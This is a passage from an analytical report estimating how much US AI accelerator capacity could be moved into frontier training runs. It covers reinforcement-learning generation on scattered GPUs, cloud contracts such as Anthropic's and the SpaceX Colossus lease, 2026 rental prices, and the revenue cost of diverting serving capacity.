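This reduces the number of closely linked accelerators that a run needs. The earlier example, a run with as many FLOP as Grok 4's and half of them in reinforcement learning, needs 406,000 H100s for 90 days. At the assumed utilizations of 40% for ordinary training and 10% for reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning takes 80% of the accelerator time. If 70% of that is generation, scattered accelerators could handle 56% of the run's accelerator time, and only about 179,000 H100s would need fast links to each other. If reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of the FLOP, the share that scattered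 accelerators could handle falls to 22%.

Accelerators have also been improving faster at running AI agents than at arithmetic. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents therefore understates how many attempts the newer chips can generate.

### Interruptible and serving accelerators

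Cloud companies sell spare GPU capacity cheaply on the condition that they can take it back at any time. *Spotlight* (2026) puts the discount at 71.5%. These GPUs are often scattered across many servers with slow links between them, so they suit generating model outputs but not training.

Wu and colleagues trained models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using a fixed cluster for the updates and adding interruptible H100s to generate attempts. When the cloud company took a GPU back, another continued its unfinished attempts from the last word, so little work was lost. Training was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on the fixed cluster alone, and each dollar bought 28 to 49% more training.

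The extra GPUs can still be idle while the fixed cluster updates the model. This happens with the image and video models that *Spotlight* studies, because their attempts finish at nearly the same time. With language models, some attempts take much longer than others, so the cluster can start training on the finished ones while the rest continue.

Gao and colleagues, at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, instead borrowed GPUs that were still serving users. Each GPU held both the serving model and the model in training, and user requests had priority. For the smaller model, 99% of requests got their first word within 338 milliseconds, below the target of 500. When the researchers switched whole GPUs back and forth between the two jobs, that figure rose to 1,166 milliseconds, because reloading a model was too slow for sudden bursts of requests.

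Training was 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast, partly because the system had more hardware. In one comparison, adding up to 64 serving GPUs to 48 dedicated ones made training 1.46 times as fast. The borrowed GPUs contributed less than dedicated ones would have, but they were also serving users within the promised delays.

After each update, the borrowed GPUs need the new version of the model. More than 95% of the parameters don't change between versions, so the researchers sent only the changes. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this took 21 seconds over a 200-gigabit connection and 89 seconds over a 1-gigabit one. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, sending the changes for a trillion-parameter model would take about 11 minutes over the faster connection, though using several connections at once would shorten that.

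Sharing a GPU may also work less well for large models. *ModelLess* (2026) instead hands over whole groups of GPUs, because a second large model would take up memory that the serving model needs to handle long conversations. Each handover causes a delay of seconds. That delay matters if demand jumps from second to second, but not if the developer moves GPUs in the evening and takes them back in the morning.

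### How far demand varies over a day

Companies usually have enough serving accelerators for their busiest hour, so some are free the rest of the time. In a 24-hour record of Microsoft's serving traffic that Gao and colleagues used, the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. A fleet just large enough for that minute would have 41% of its capacity free on average. DeepSeek's demand was steadier. Over 24 hours in February 2025, it used at most 278 nodes for serving and 227 on average, so an average of 18% of those 278 nodes were free.

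The actual amount of idle computing capacity can be higher, because companies also keep spare capacity for sudden bursts of demand. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs, average compute utilization was 19%. This is a poor guide to a frontier developer's fleet, because the model was small and demand fluctuates proportionally more on eight GPUs than on a hundred thousand.

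Developers also already use some of the night-time capacity. Anthropic runs research on the same pool of accelerators that serves its customers, and DeepSeek was doing this in early 2025. A developer that runs experiments when customer demand is low can use those hours for a final training run only by giving up the experiments. Customers in other time zones and agents that work overnight can also raise night-time demand, which leaves less spare capacity.

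Even pretraining could use capacity that is free for only part of the day. Douillard and colleagues simulated a run in which extra groups of chips joined and left. When the number of groups doubled for half of the run's computing, training took 25% less time, the saving expected if the extra chips lost no time. With ordinary data parallelism, the same extra chips made training 2% slower, because copying the model to them and synchronizing over longer distances took more time than the extra chips saved. The simulated model had only 2 billion parameters. A frontier model might gain less because it has far more data to copy.

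### Sorting the US stock

These limits divide US AI chips into groups by how well they could support a frontier training run. The group sizes are for the end of 2025 because the estimates of each developer's use are from that date. The United States then had about 8 to 11 million H100-equivalents running.

| Usability | Accelerators | Size (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at once | Frontier developers' experiments and other development work on training clusters | At most 3–4 million |
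| Pretraining with some loss | Recent accelerators that serve users or do other work at large sites | 2–3 million serving frontier developers' users worldwide; the rest unknown |
| Generating attempts only | Small or poorly connected clusters, interruptible GPUs, serving capacity free for part of the day | Unknown, except for 0.4–1.2 million free part of the day |
| Unusable | Broken accelerators and those with too little memory or no suitable software | Probably small |

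The figure of 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents comes from assuming that the five frontier developers use half to two thirds of their 6.1 million for development, as OpenAI and Anthropic seem to. If all of that capacity were in the United States, it would be 27% to 50% of the US stock. The true share is lower, because developers also rent capacity abroad and because part of development is inference, which can run on accelerators unsuited to pretraining. The 3 to 4 million also includes chips already in use for final training runs.

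No single run could use all of this capacity, since it belongs to five competing projects. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for development, it had about 870,000 available, probably at several sites. That is nearly five times as many as the Grok 4 run needed, assuming that run lasted 90 days at 35% utilization.

The remaining third to half of the five developers' capacity served users. It is probably the best of the capacity that a developer could use for pretraining with some loss, because much of it is recent accelerators that the developer already has software for. The loss could be as small as the 4% in Nvidia's test if the sites have fast connections. Nobody has published a figure for the loss with mixed accelerators at many sites.

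If the five developers' demand varied as much as DeepSeek's or Microsoft's, an average of 18 to 41% of their serving capacity, or 0.4 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, was free. These accelerators serve users at busy times, so they don't add to the 2 to 3 million. Research may already use many of them at night.

About 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide were outside the frontier developers, and they are the hardest to classify. Many are recent Nvidia GPUs that could train large models if they were in one place. No public source shows how many are at large sites with fast links and how many are in clusters of a few hundred. Software alone won't combine the scattered chips in one training run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale. It also found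 that the developers who attempt it are unlikely to gather enough computing capacity this decade. Cloud companies have the accelerators and private networks that those developers lack, but customer contracts limit how they can use them.

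## Capacity held by cloud companies and their customers

A tenant decides which jobs its rented accelerators do until the contract ends, when the owner decides who gets them next. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity, so they can switch accelerators from serving users to training without asking anyone, but only the ones they already rent. Google and Meta own most of the capacity they use, so they could give their frontier labs more of it by taking it from cloud customers, advertising and other products.

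### How Google and Meta divide their fleets

Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute would serve Google Cloud in 2025, and just over half in 2026. It is unclear whether she meant power, money or computing capacity. Google Cloud rents accelerators to outside customers, but it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate how much of both Google Cloud's share and the rest was DeepMind's.

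Its model gives DeepMind 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the whole fleet, with a 90% interval of 32 to 67%. The 35% is based on Google probably selling less AI to businesses than Anthropic and OpenAI do, which makes it unlikely that Gemini for businesses needed more than half of Cloud's accelerators.

The 57% is more of a guess. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, nearly as much as OpenAI's $19 billion in research and development expenses. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's computing capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because it would leave only a tenth of Google's capacity for consumer versions of Gemini, search, maps, ad ranking and everything else outside Cloud.

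By median estimates, DeepMind used 1.6 million of the 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Google had running at the end of 2025. Outside cloud customers used about 1.1 million, and Google's other products used about 0.7 million. Google could decide internally to reassign the 0.7 million, but it has promised much of the 1.1 million to customers, including Anthropic.

Meta's split is simpler but no better documented. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier lab accounts for about half of Meta's capacity, with a range of 33 to 80%. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, took 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. According to SemiAnalysis, the lab accounted for roughly half of the capacity Meta added in 2025.

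Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommender systems. This doesn't show that most of its AI spending went to recommender systems, because the core business also needs ordinary servers and buildings. If 70% of the spending was for AI and 51% was for the core business, recommender systems could have received as little as 30% of the AI spending.

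The median estimate is that about 0.8 million of Meta's 1.7 million running H100-equivalents were outside the lab. Meta has a strong reason to keep them outside it, since it earns over $200 billion a year from advertising and credits recommender systems with much of its recent growth.

When Google and Meta needed more capacity, both rented it from other companies. In 2025 Meta signed or reportedly signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that would cost $7 to 8 billion a year. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs and can end the contract on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026). Google would apparently rather pay that than take accelerators away from its own customers and products. A freeze would make renting harder, and Google would then have to reconsider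 taking them.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon both develop their own models. Epoch AI thinks these projects might have a lot of computing capacity, but it has no estimate for either company's.

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would draw about 1.2 gigawatts, and Anthropic probably used about 0.7 gigawatts of that, or 58%. By this rough estimate, the other 42% would be about 0.4 million H100-equivalents, shared between Amazon's own projects and its other customers. Amazon also owns many Nvidia GPUs, but how it divides them isn't public.

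Microsoft rents out accelerators to customers including OpenAI and, since November 2026, Anthropic, but it also rents accelerators from other companies. It has long been CoreWeave's main customer and almost certainly accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Since Microsoft rents so much capacity from others, it probably has few idle accelerators of its own.

### What Anthropic has signed

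Large cloud contracts usually run for years, and SemiAnalysis describes five as typical. The customer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. In return, it gets an assured supply, usually at a lower price than on the short-term market.

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments contain the most detailed public account of such contracts. The table uses figures from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the first amendment.

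| Supplier | Amount (billions) | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 | Equipment leases | Not reported |
| Google | At least $121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by the supplier |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 | Through 2029 | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 | To April 2036 | Serious breach by the supplier |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 | From November 2026 | Serious breach by the supplier |
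| Nscale | $44.6 | To 2033 | Depends on Nscale's financing |
| Lambda | $41.3 | To 2034 | $34.9 billion ends if Lambda can't lease a facility |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft $276.2 billion regardless of use, though it pays only as they deliver the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The contracts presumably protect Anthropic too. If a supplier took back accelerators it had promised, that breach would let Anthropic cancel and sue for damages. This protection matters because all three suppliers compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

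News reports give very different totals for these commitments:

- $518 billion or more, from a Reuters report in September on a confidential draft of the prospectus. About 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.
- $542 to $567 billion, from Forlini, who added $125 to $150 billion of capacity due between 2028 and 2031 to $417 billion of other contracts.
- At least $475 billion for cloud services, or up to $750 billion with chip leases, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.
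- Up to $807 billion, from MarketWatch, which mixed firm commitments with possible spending.
- $895.4 billion, from Anthropic's amendment of November 2, and $900.9 billion from the amendment of November 10.

Anthropic blacked out its total computing commitments in the first public version of its IPO filing, so journalists calculated their own totals in October, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. They differed over whether to include chip leases, capacity that suppliers might never deliver, and contracts that Anthropic could end early. Leases alone make a large difference, since by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The November figures are the best for total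 commitments, but they leave out the Google chips that Anthropic expects between 2028 and 2031.

These totals don't measure how much running capacity Anthropic controls. Of the $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, and about half falls due after 2030. Much of the money is for accelerators that suppliers have yet to install, some in buildings that haven't been built. About $213.8 billion is subject to conditions such as financing, facilities and permits, or to termination rights. A freeze would stop suppliers from meeting many of those conditions. Anthropic would then keep the accelerators it already had, and it could bid for others with the money it no longer owed for new ones.

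Anthropic's contracts with its own customers are much looser. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than it earned in the second quarter. It has therefore promised most customers little long-term capacity, so lost revenue would be the main obstacle to moving accelerators from users to training. Customer contracts are becoming less loose, because Anthropic now offers businesses lower prices in return for multi-year minimums.

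### Models on other companies' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude or to OpenAI's models through their cloud services. If OpenAI withdrew its models from Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft could run another model on the same accelerators, so OpenAI would gain no computing capacity.

The financial terms also affect who could move these accelerators. Until a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's revenue from such services and paid nothing for the computing. It now receives no share. Microsoft keeps the revenue and owns and pays for the accelerators, so OpenAI has no obvious claim on them.

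It is less clear whether Anthropic could redirect the capacity that serves its models to Amazon's and Google's cloud customers. Anthropic pays for that capacity and counts all the revenue as its own, then gives the cloud company a share, so it might be able to redirect some of it. But customers use it through Amazon's or Google's platforms, and the agreements that would settle the question aren't public. The cloud companies' shares came to $360 million in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers that hosted services brought in roughly $1 billion and used about 10% of Anthropic's compute, or around 120,000 H100-equivalents.

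### The Colossus lease

The largest known transfer of running accelerators between frontier developers took place in May 2026. On May 6, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use Colossus 1 in Memphis, a site of more than 300 megawatts. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise its products' usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that the agreements also covered part of Colossus 2 and that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029.

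Colossus 1 has 230,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's whole deal covered about 325,000 GPUs, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*, so about 95,000 were at Colossus 2. If the GPUs at Colossus 2 were all Blackwells, Anthropic got just over half a million H100-equivalents. That would be nearly three times as many as Grok 4's training run needed and about 3% of the US stock in June.

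The transfer was fast and required no construction or wait for a power connection. Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while SpaceX handed over the capacity, then the full price from July.

The lease was financially attractive to SpaceX, though that doesn't establish that the company preferred rent to training. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the lease brought in $3.75 billion a quarter at the full price.

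But SpaceX gave up a site that it had trouble using. Communication delays and mismatched chips had hampered its attempts to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Meanwhile, SpaceX kept training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Accelerators that are hard to include in one company's training run can still be valuable to another company that needs to serve users.

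SpaceX also made sure it could get the capacity back. Under the original terms, either side could end the deal by giving 90 days' notice after the first three months. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called the deal a 180-day lease and wrote that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

Later changes to the deal suggest that SpaceX came to value the rent more than the flexibility. By October, the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. They also pushed back the earliest date for giving notice from August 2026 to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The $120.5 billion in Anthropic's filing is the most it would pay if neither side leaves early. Anthropic reportedly accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's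 revenue in the third quarter, so ending the lease would be expensive for SpaceX.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic will stay. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes an unconfirmed account, from November, of a meeting with analysts, which suggested that the lease would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. A week later, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*, he said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts. There is no contract for that, and Musk has an interest in making demand look strong.

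The lease is good evidence that a large block of accelerators can be transferred to another company within weeks, but weaker evidence of what SpaceX would do under a freeze. SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 while Colossus 2 was growing, and it expected to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from 1.7 in September. Without new construction, SpaceX's own projects would lose the use of any accelerators it leased out until the lease ended.

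### How capacity could change hands under a freeze

The quickest route is for a company to reassign accelerators it already controls, since no outside customer would have to agree. By median estimates for the end of 2025, Google and Meta could move up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents from their other products to their labs. Moving all of them would raise DeepMind's capacity by nearly half, Meta's lab's by more than 80%, and the five frontier developers' combined capacity by about a quarter. However, engineers would need time to adapt the software, and some of the accelerators are probably in places with poor network links. Advertising managers would also resist, because their systems pay for the companies' other work.

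Google could also give DeepMind some of the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that its cloud customers use, but mostly when their contracts end. If customers signed a five-year contract for every accelerator when it was new, the contracts expiring in 2027 and 2028 would cover chips sold in 2022 and 2023, which make up less than 4% of all the capacity sold by September 2026. If the contracts were for three years, those expiring in 2027 and 2028 would cover chips sold in 2024 and 2025, or about 44%. Actual contracts vary a lot, so the true share is probably in between.

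An expired contract doesn't necessarily free accelerators for frontier training. The existing customer may pay more to keep them, or the owner may want them for its own product. Frontier developers could also lose capacity when a contract ends. SpaceX could give Anthropic notice in January and March 2027 and have all its capacity back by about the middle of the year. Anthropic's supply from Google and Amazon is safer because those contracts last into the 2030s. Amazon has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah. Cutting off Anthropic's supply would damage their own investments.

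A developer that can't wait for contracts to expire can try to outbid other tenants. Anthropic could afford to bid high. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, and raised about $81.3 billion more when it listed its shares in November. If a tenant has a long contract, the developer has to persuade the tenant to give up its capacity and the owner to accept a new tenant. If the capacity is on a short contract, a higher offer to the owner may be enough, and the transfer could take weeks, as it did at Colossus 1.

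There is little evidence that outbidding thousands of smaller tenants would work. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, nearly the same as the $5.03 billion SpaceX earned from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match but draws no firm conclusion from it. If both sums are for the same accelerators, Anthropic got nearly all of its short-term capacity from one rival with very large sites. Buying it from many small tenants would take longer and yield clusters that are less useful for pretraining.

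Nvidia GPUs are easy to lease to a new customer because many companies can use them. Google's TPUs suit fewer users, so an analyst at the rating agency KBRA considers them harder to lease again. In a freeze, that difficulty could help the few developers that already have TPU software, because they would face fewer rival bidders.

A merger would transfer a company's accelerators and rental contracts at once, if the suppliers allowed the contracts to pass to the new owner. SpaceX has absorbed xAI, and in 2026 it bought Cursor, which makes programming software. Their teams now develop models together, so Epoch AI plans to count their compute as one fleet. A merger of two frontier developers would have a much larger effect. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 1.7 times as many as OpenAI alone. But much of Anthropic's share was Trainium2 chips,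 which OpenAI's software did not run on at scale.

US antitrust agencies review large mergers before they close and can ask a court to block one that would substantially reduce competition. Because there are only five frontier developers, a merger between two of them would probably face a long review. Developers could instead stay separate and pool accelerators for one training run, but they would have to share their methods and agree on who owns the model. Antitrust law also covers agreements between competitors. A government that wanted a larger run during a freeze might exempt them, but one that had imposed the freeze to slow AI development would have little reason to.

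## What moving capacity would cost, and what companies do when capacity is short

Moving 500,000 H100-equivalents from users to a training run for 90 days would cost a developer about $3 billion if it could rent replacements at late-2026 prices. If it couldn't, it would lose perhaps $10 to $15 billion in revenue. When developers ran short of capacity in 2026, they limited how much people could use their models and rented more accelerators. Even then, Anthropic used most of its compute for development.

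### Two measures of the cost

The opportunity cost of training on an accelerator is the value of the best other use the company gives up. It doesn't include rent under a long contract, because the company owes that rent however it uses the accelerator.

If a developer moves its own accelerators to training and can rent others to serve its users, the cost is the market price of renting the same capacity. If there is nothing to rent, the cost is the revenue it loses by turning users away. A developer that needs a few thousand accelerators can usually find them at some price. But few owners could offer 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is about as much as Anthropic got in its first deal for SpaceX's Colossus sites.

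Over 90 days, 500,000 H100-equivalents provide 1.08 billion hours of computing (500,000 × 24 × 90). At 35% utilization in 16-bit terms, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.7 times the estimate for Grok 4. In late 2025 an H100 cost roughly $1.50 to $2.00 an hour on a long contract, so renting this capacity would have cost $1.6 to $2.2 billion. Prices have risen a lot since then.

### Rental prices in late 2026

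The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By April, contract prices mostly ranged from $2.10 to $2.70, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The same page lists H100s rented without a contract as sold out from February, so some customers could not rent one at the advertised price.

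Prices rose further over the summer. On Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month before, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, cost $6.75. The newer B300 rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The B300 prices come from Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks over 200 data center companies.

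Since B200s and B300s count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, their prices are comparable once converted:

| Accelerator and measure | Date | Price per hour | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| H100, Ornn | Early September 2026 | $3.28 | $3.28 |
| H100, completed transactions | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $2.74 |
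| B200, Ornn | Early September 2026 | $6.75 | $2.70 |
| B300, Liquid Compute | November 2025 | $4.55 | $1.82 |
| B300, Liquid Compute | Late November 2026 | $7.19 | $2.88 |

The October transaction price comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), which also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for that week. Advertised prices can be too high because they can include offers that no customer has accepted.

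The sources disagree more about how fast prices rose. B200 rents rose 120% between January and October and H100 rents rose 35%, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. But B200 rents rose only from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August, according to figures from another data company, Silicon Data, in iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 hardly moved between July 2025 and March 2026, even as contracts became much more expensive. The index gives the most weight to hyperscalers, whose prices may change slowly. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily rental prices in December, notes that prices also vary by type of service and contract.

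A reasonable late-2026 price is therefore $2.70 to $3.30 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, the 500,000 H100-equivalents would rent for $2.9 to $3.6 billion, around 70% more than at the older price.

A developer that needed such a large block quickly might have to pay more. Anthropic's original rent for its Colossus capacity, $1.25 billion a month, works out to about $3.30 per H100-equivalent per hour. Google's rent for its 110,000 SpaceX GPUs comes to about $4.50. At those rates, renting the block for the 90 days would cost $3.6 to $4.9 billion.

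Capacity for later delivery is cheaper. In November, SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and offered capacity for early 2027 at about $5, according to ITHome's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, which relays a SemiAnalysis report. The $5 offer works out to $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, or $2.2 billion for the whole block. The price is probably low partly because buyers and sellers expect many more accelerators to come online in 2027. Under a construction freeze they would not, and the discount would probably disappear.

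### The revenue that would be lost

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of how much revenue serving capacity brings in. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. That is about $6.80 of revenue per dollar of serving cost, up from about $1.14 a year earlier. If the 500,000 H100-equivalents cost $1.6 to $2.2 billion to rent and brought in revenue at the 2026 rate, moving them to training would give up $11 to $15 billion in revenue, or $10 to $14 per H100-equivalent per hour.

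The calculation uses the older rental price because Anthropic got most of its first-half capacity under contracts signed well before then. It would be a mistake to multiply the $6.80 by late-2026 rents, which would give more than $20 billion, because customers don't automatically pay more when the developer's rent goes up.

Anthropic's third-quarter figures allow a rough check with newer prices. It had about $17 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion on all its compute. If half of that spending went to serving users, which is possible given how much expensive short-term capacity it rented, it brought in about $3.40 in revenue per dollar of serving cost. Multiplying that by the late-2026 rental value of $2.9 to $3.6 billion gives lost revenue of $10 to $12 billion. The two estimates are fairly close because higher rents and lower revenue per dollar nearly cancel out.

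Anthropic alone could not have achieved either result in the first half of the year. At $1.50 to $2.00 an hour each, what it spent on serving paying customers would have rented only 270,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents, so it could not have moved 500,000 away from them. In the third quarter, a loss of $10 to $15 billion would have been most of its revenue. The example fits a developer with more serving capacity, or several developers that each gave up part of theirs.

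Anthropic would also lose less cash than revenue, because some of its expenses would fall with sales. Tom's Hardware calculated that the company keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. If all of those fees and marketing costs fell in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would save 19 cents for each dollar of revenue it lost, and the loss would be $9 to $12 billion instead of $11 to $15 billion. It would save less in practice, because some marketing costs don't depend on sales. It would not save any serving costs, since the accelerators would keep running.

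### Why the first accelerators cost less than the average

A developer freeing up capacity would start with the users who bring in the least money. Suppose it earns an average of $12 an hour from each H100-equivalent that serves users. Of these chips, 10% serve free users and earn nothing, 30% earn $4 an hour and 60% earn $18. The developer could then free 40% of its serving capacity by giving up 10% of its revenue.

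These numbers are invented, but free use is a real source of capacity. It cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, enough to rent 75,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents for those six months at $1.50 to $2.00 an hour. Ending free access would have freed less than a fifth of the capacity in the example. Any more would have had to come from paying customers or research.

A developer can also raise prices, though how far depends on competition. If it served a fifth less use and charged 15% more for the rest, its revenue would fall by only 8%. Anthropic instead lowered prices in September 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. It said lower prices and better efficiency together cut customers' costs by about 40% per task and 25% for typical workloads. To the extent that a task now needs less computing, the company can serve the same customers with fewer accelerators.

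The loss also depends on how much of the serving capacity is moved. The five frontier developers used 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents to serve users at the end of 2025. Moving 500,000 of these would take a sixth to a quarter of the total, and the developers could cut the least valuable uses. If a single developer with only 600,000 serving users moved the same amount, it would cut off nearly all its users, so the value lost per H100-equivalent would be close to the average.

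### What the estimate leaves out

Some customers would not come back after the 90 days. If the developer lost $12 billion of revenue during the run, and customers who accounted for a quarter of that revenue stayed away for another year, it would lose a further $12 billion. Businesses are especially likely to leave if they have built products on a model that becomes unavailable. The developer might also have to compensate customers whose contracts guarantee a level of service.

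Investors could react even more strongly, because they value these companies for their growth. Early reports put Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, which the newsletter thezvi called "not good growth" by the company's standards. Estimates of the company's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%, although investors already knew it had had a difficult quarter. For a company worth $1 trillion, 4% would be $40 billion, several times the revenue in the worked example. A deliberate cut in revenue might cause a larger fall, or none if investors believed the training run would produce a much better model.

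### Which uses would be cheapest to give up

The table compares five sources of capacity by what a company would lose for each H100-equivalent it moved. It lists them roughly from the smallest loss to the largest for a single 90-day run.

| Current use | Immediate loss per hour | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Little or nothing | Fewer future subscribers |
| Experiments | No revenue | Slower research |
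| Cloud tenants | About $2.70 to $3.30 in rent | Damages if a contract is still running, and lost customers |
| Paying users of AI models | $10 to $14 on average, less for the first to go | Customers who don't return |
| Recommender systems | Unknown, possibly more than for paying users | Less advertising revenue until the accelerators return |

Experiments rank low only because they bring in no money during the run. A developer would lose little by stopping the least promising ones, but stopping all of them for three months would leave its researchers with no tested ideas for the next model. That could hurt the developer more than losing some customers.

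Only companies that own accelerators, such as Google, can take capacity back from cloud tenants. An owner that does this when a contract ends loses the market rent. If it did so earlier, it would also have to compensate the tenant for the cost of replacement capacity, which during a shortage could be far more than the rent in the contract.

The value of the computing used for recommender systems is the hardest to estimate. Meta earns over $200 billion a year from advertising and had about 0.8 million H100-equivalents outside its frontier lab at the end of 2025. If all the advertising revenue depended on that capacity, each H100-equivalent would bring in about $29 an hour. That figure is much too high, because Meta could still sell advertisements with simpler ranking and also uses chips of its own design.

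Renting 80,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of Meta's total outside the lab, would cost about $2.1 billion a year at $3 an hour. Moving that many from its recommender systems would cost more than that if it reduced advertising revenue by just over 1%. Meta chose to rent, with cloud contracts that cost $7 to $8 billion a year, so it probably expected to lose at least that much by moving its own accelerators instead. Google's deal with SpaceX, at about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, suggests that Google also expected to lose at least as much as the rent, unless moving its own accelerators would have taken too long.

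OpenAI and Anthropic don't have large cloud businesses or recommender systems to take capacity from, so they would have to take it from free users, experiments and paying users.

### How developers rationed capacity in 2026

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer that protected its research during a shortage. It reported more demand than it could serve in the first half of 2026, yet at least two thirds of its compute spending, or $5.93 billion, went to development and internal use. If it had moved a tenth of that to serving customers, it would have earned about $4 billion more at the average of $6.80 in revenue per dollar spent on serving, or $1 billion more if the extra customers had paid only a quarter of the average. Anthropic must have expected the research to be worth more than that, unless something else kept it from serving those customers.

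Demand may exceed capacity only in the busiest hours, and research may use accelerators that would otherwise be idle at night. But idle hours are unlikely to account for two thirds of Anthropic's spending, because only 18 to 41% of serving capacity was free on average in the serving records from Microsoft and DeepSeek. Caution is also warranted because a company selling shares benefits from describing demand as unlimited.

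Anthropic instead tightened the limits on Claude during busy hours in the spring of 2026, then arranged for more capacity, according to Inc. Russia. It used the first Colossus lease to raise those limits, and in the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. So far it has responded to shortages mostly by renting more, without large cuts to research or paid use. Under a freeze it would have to choose between the two much more often.

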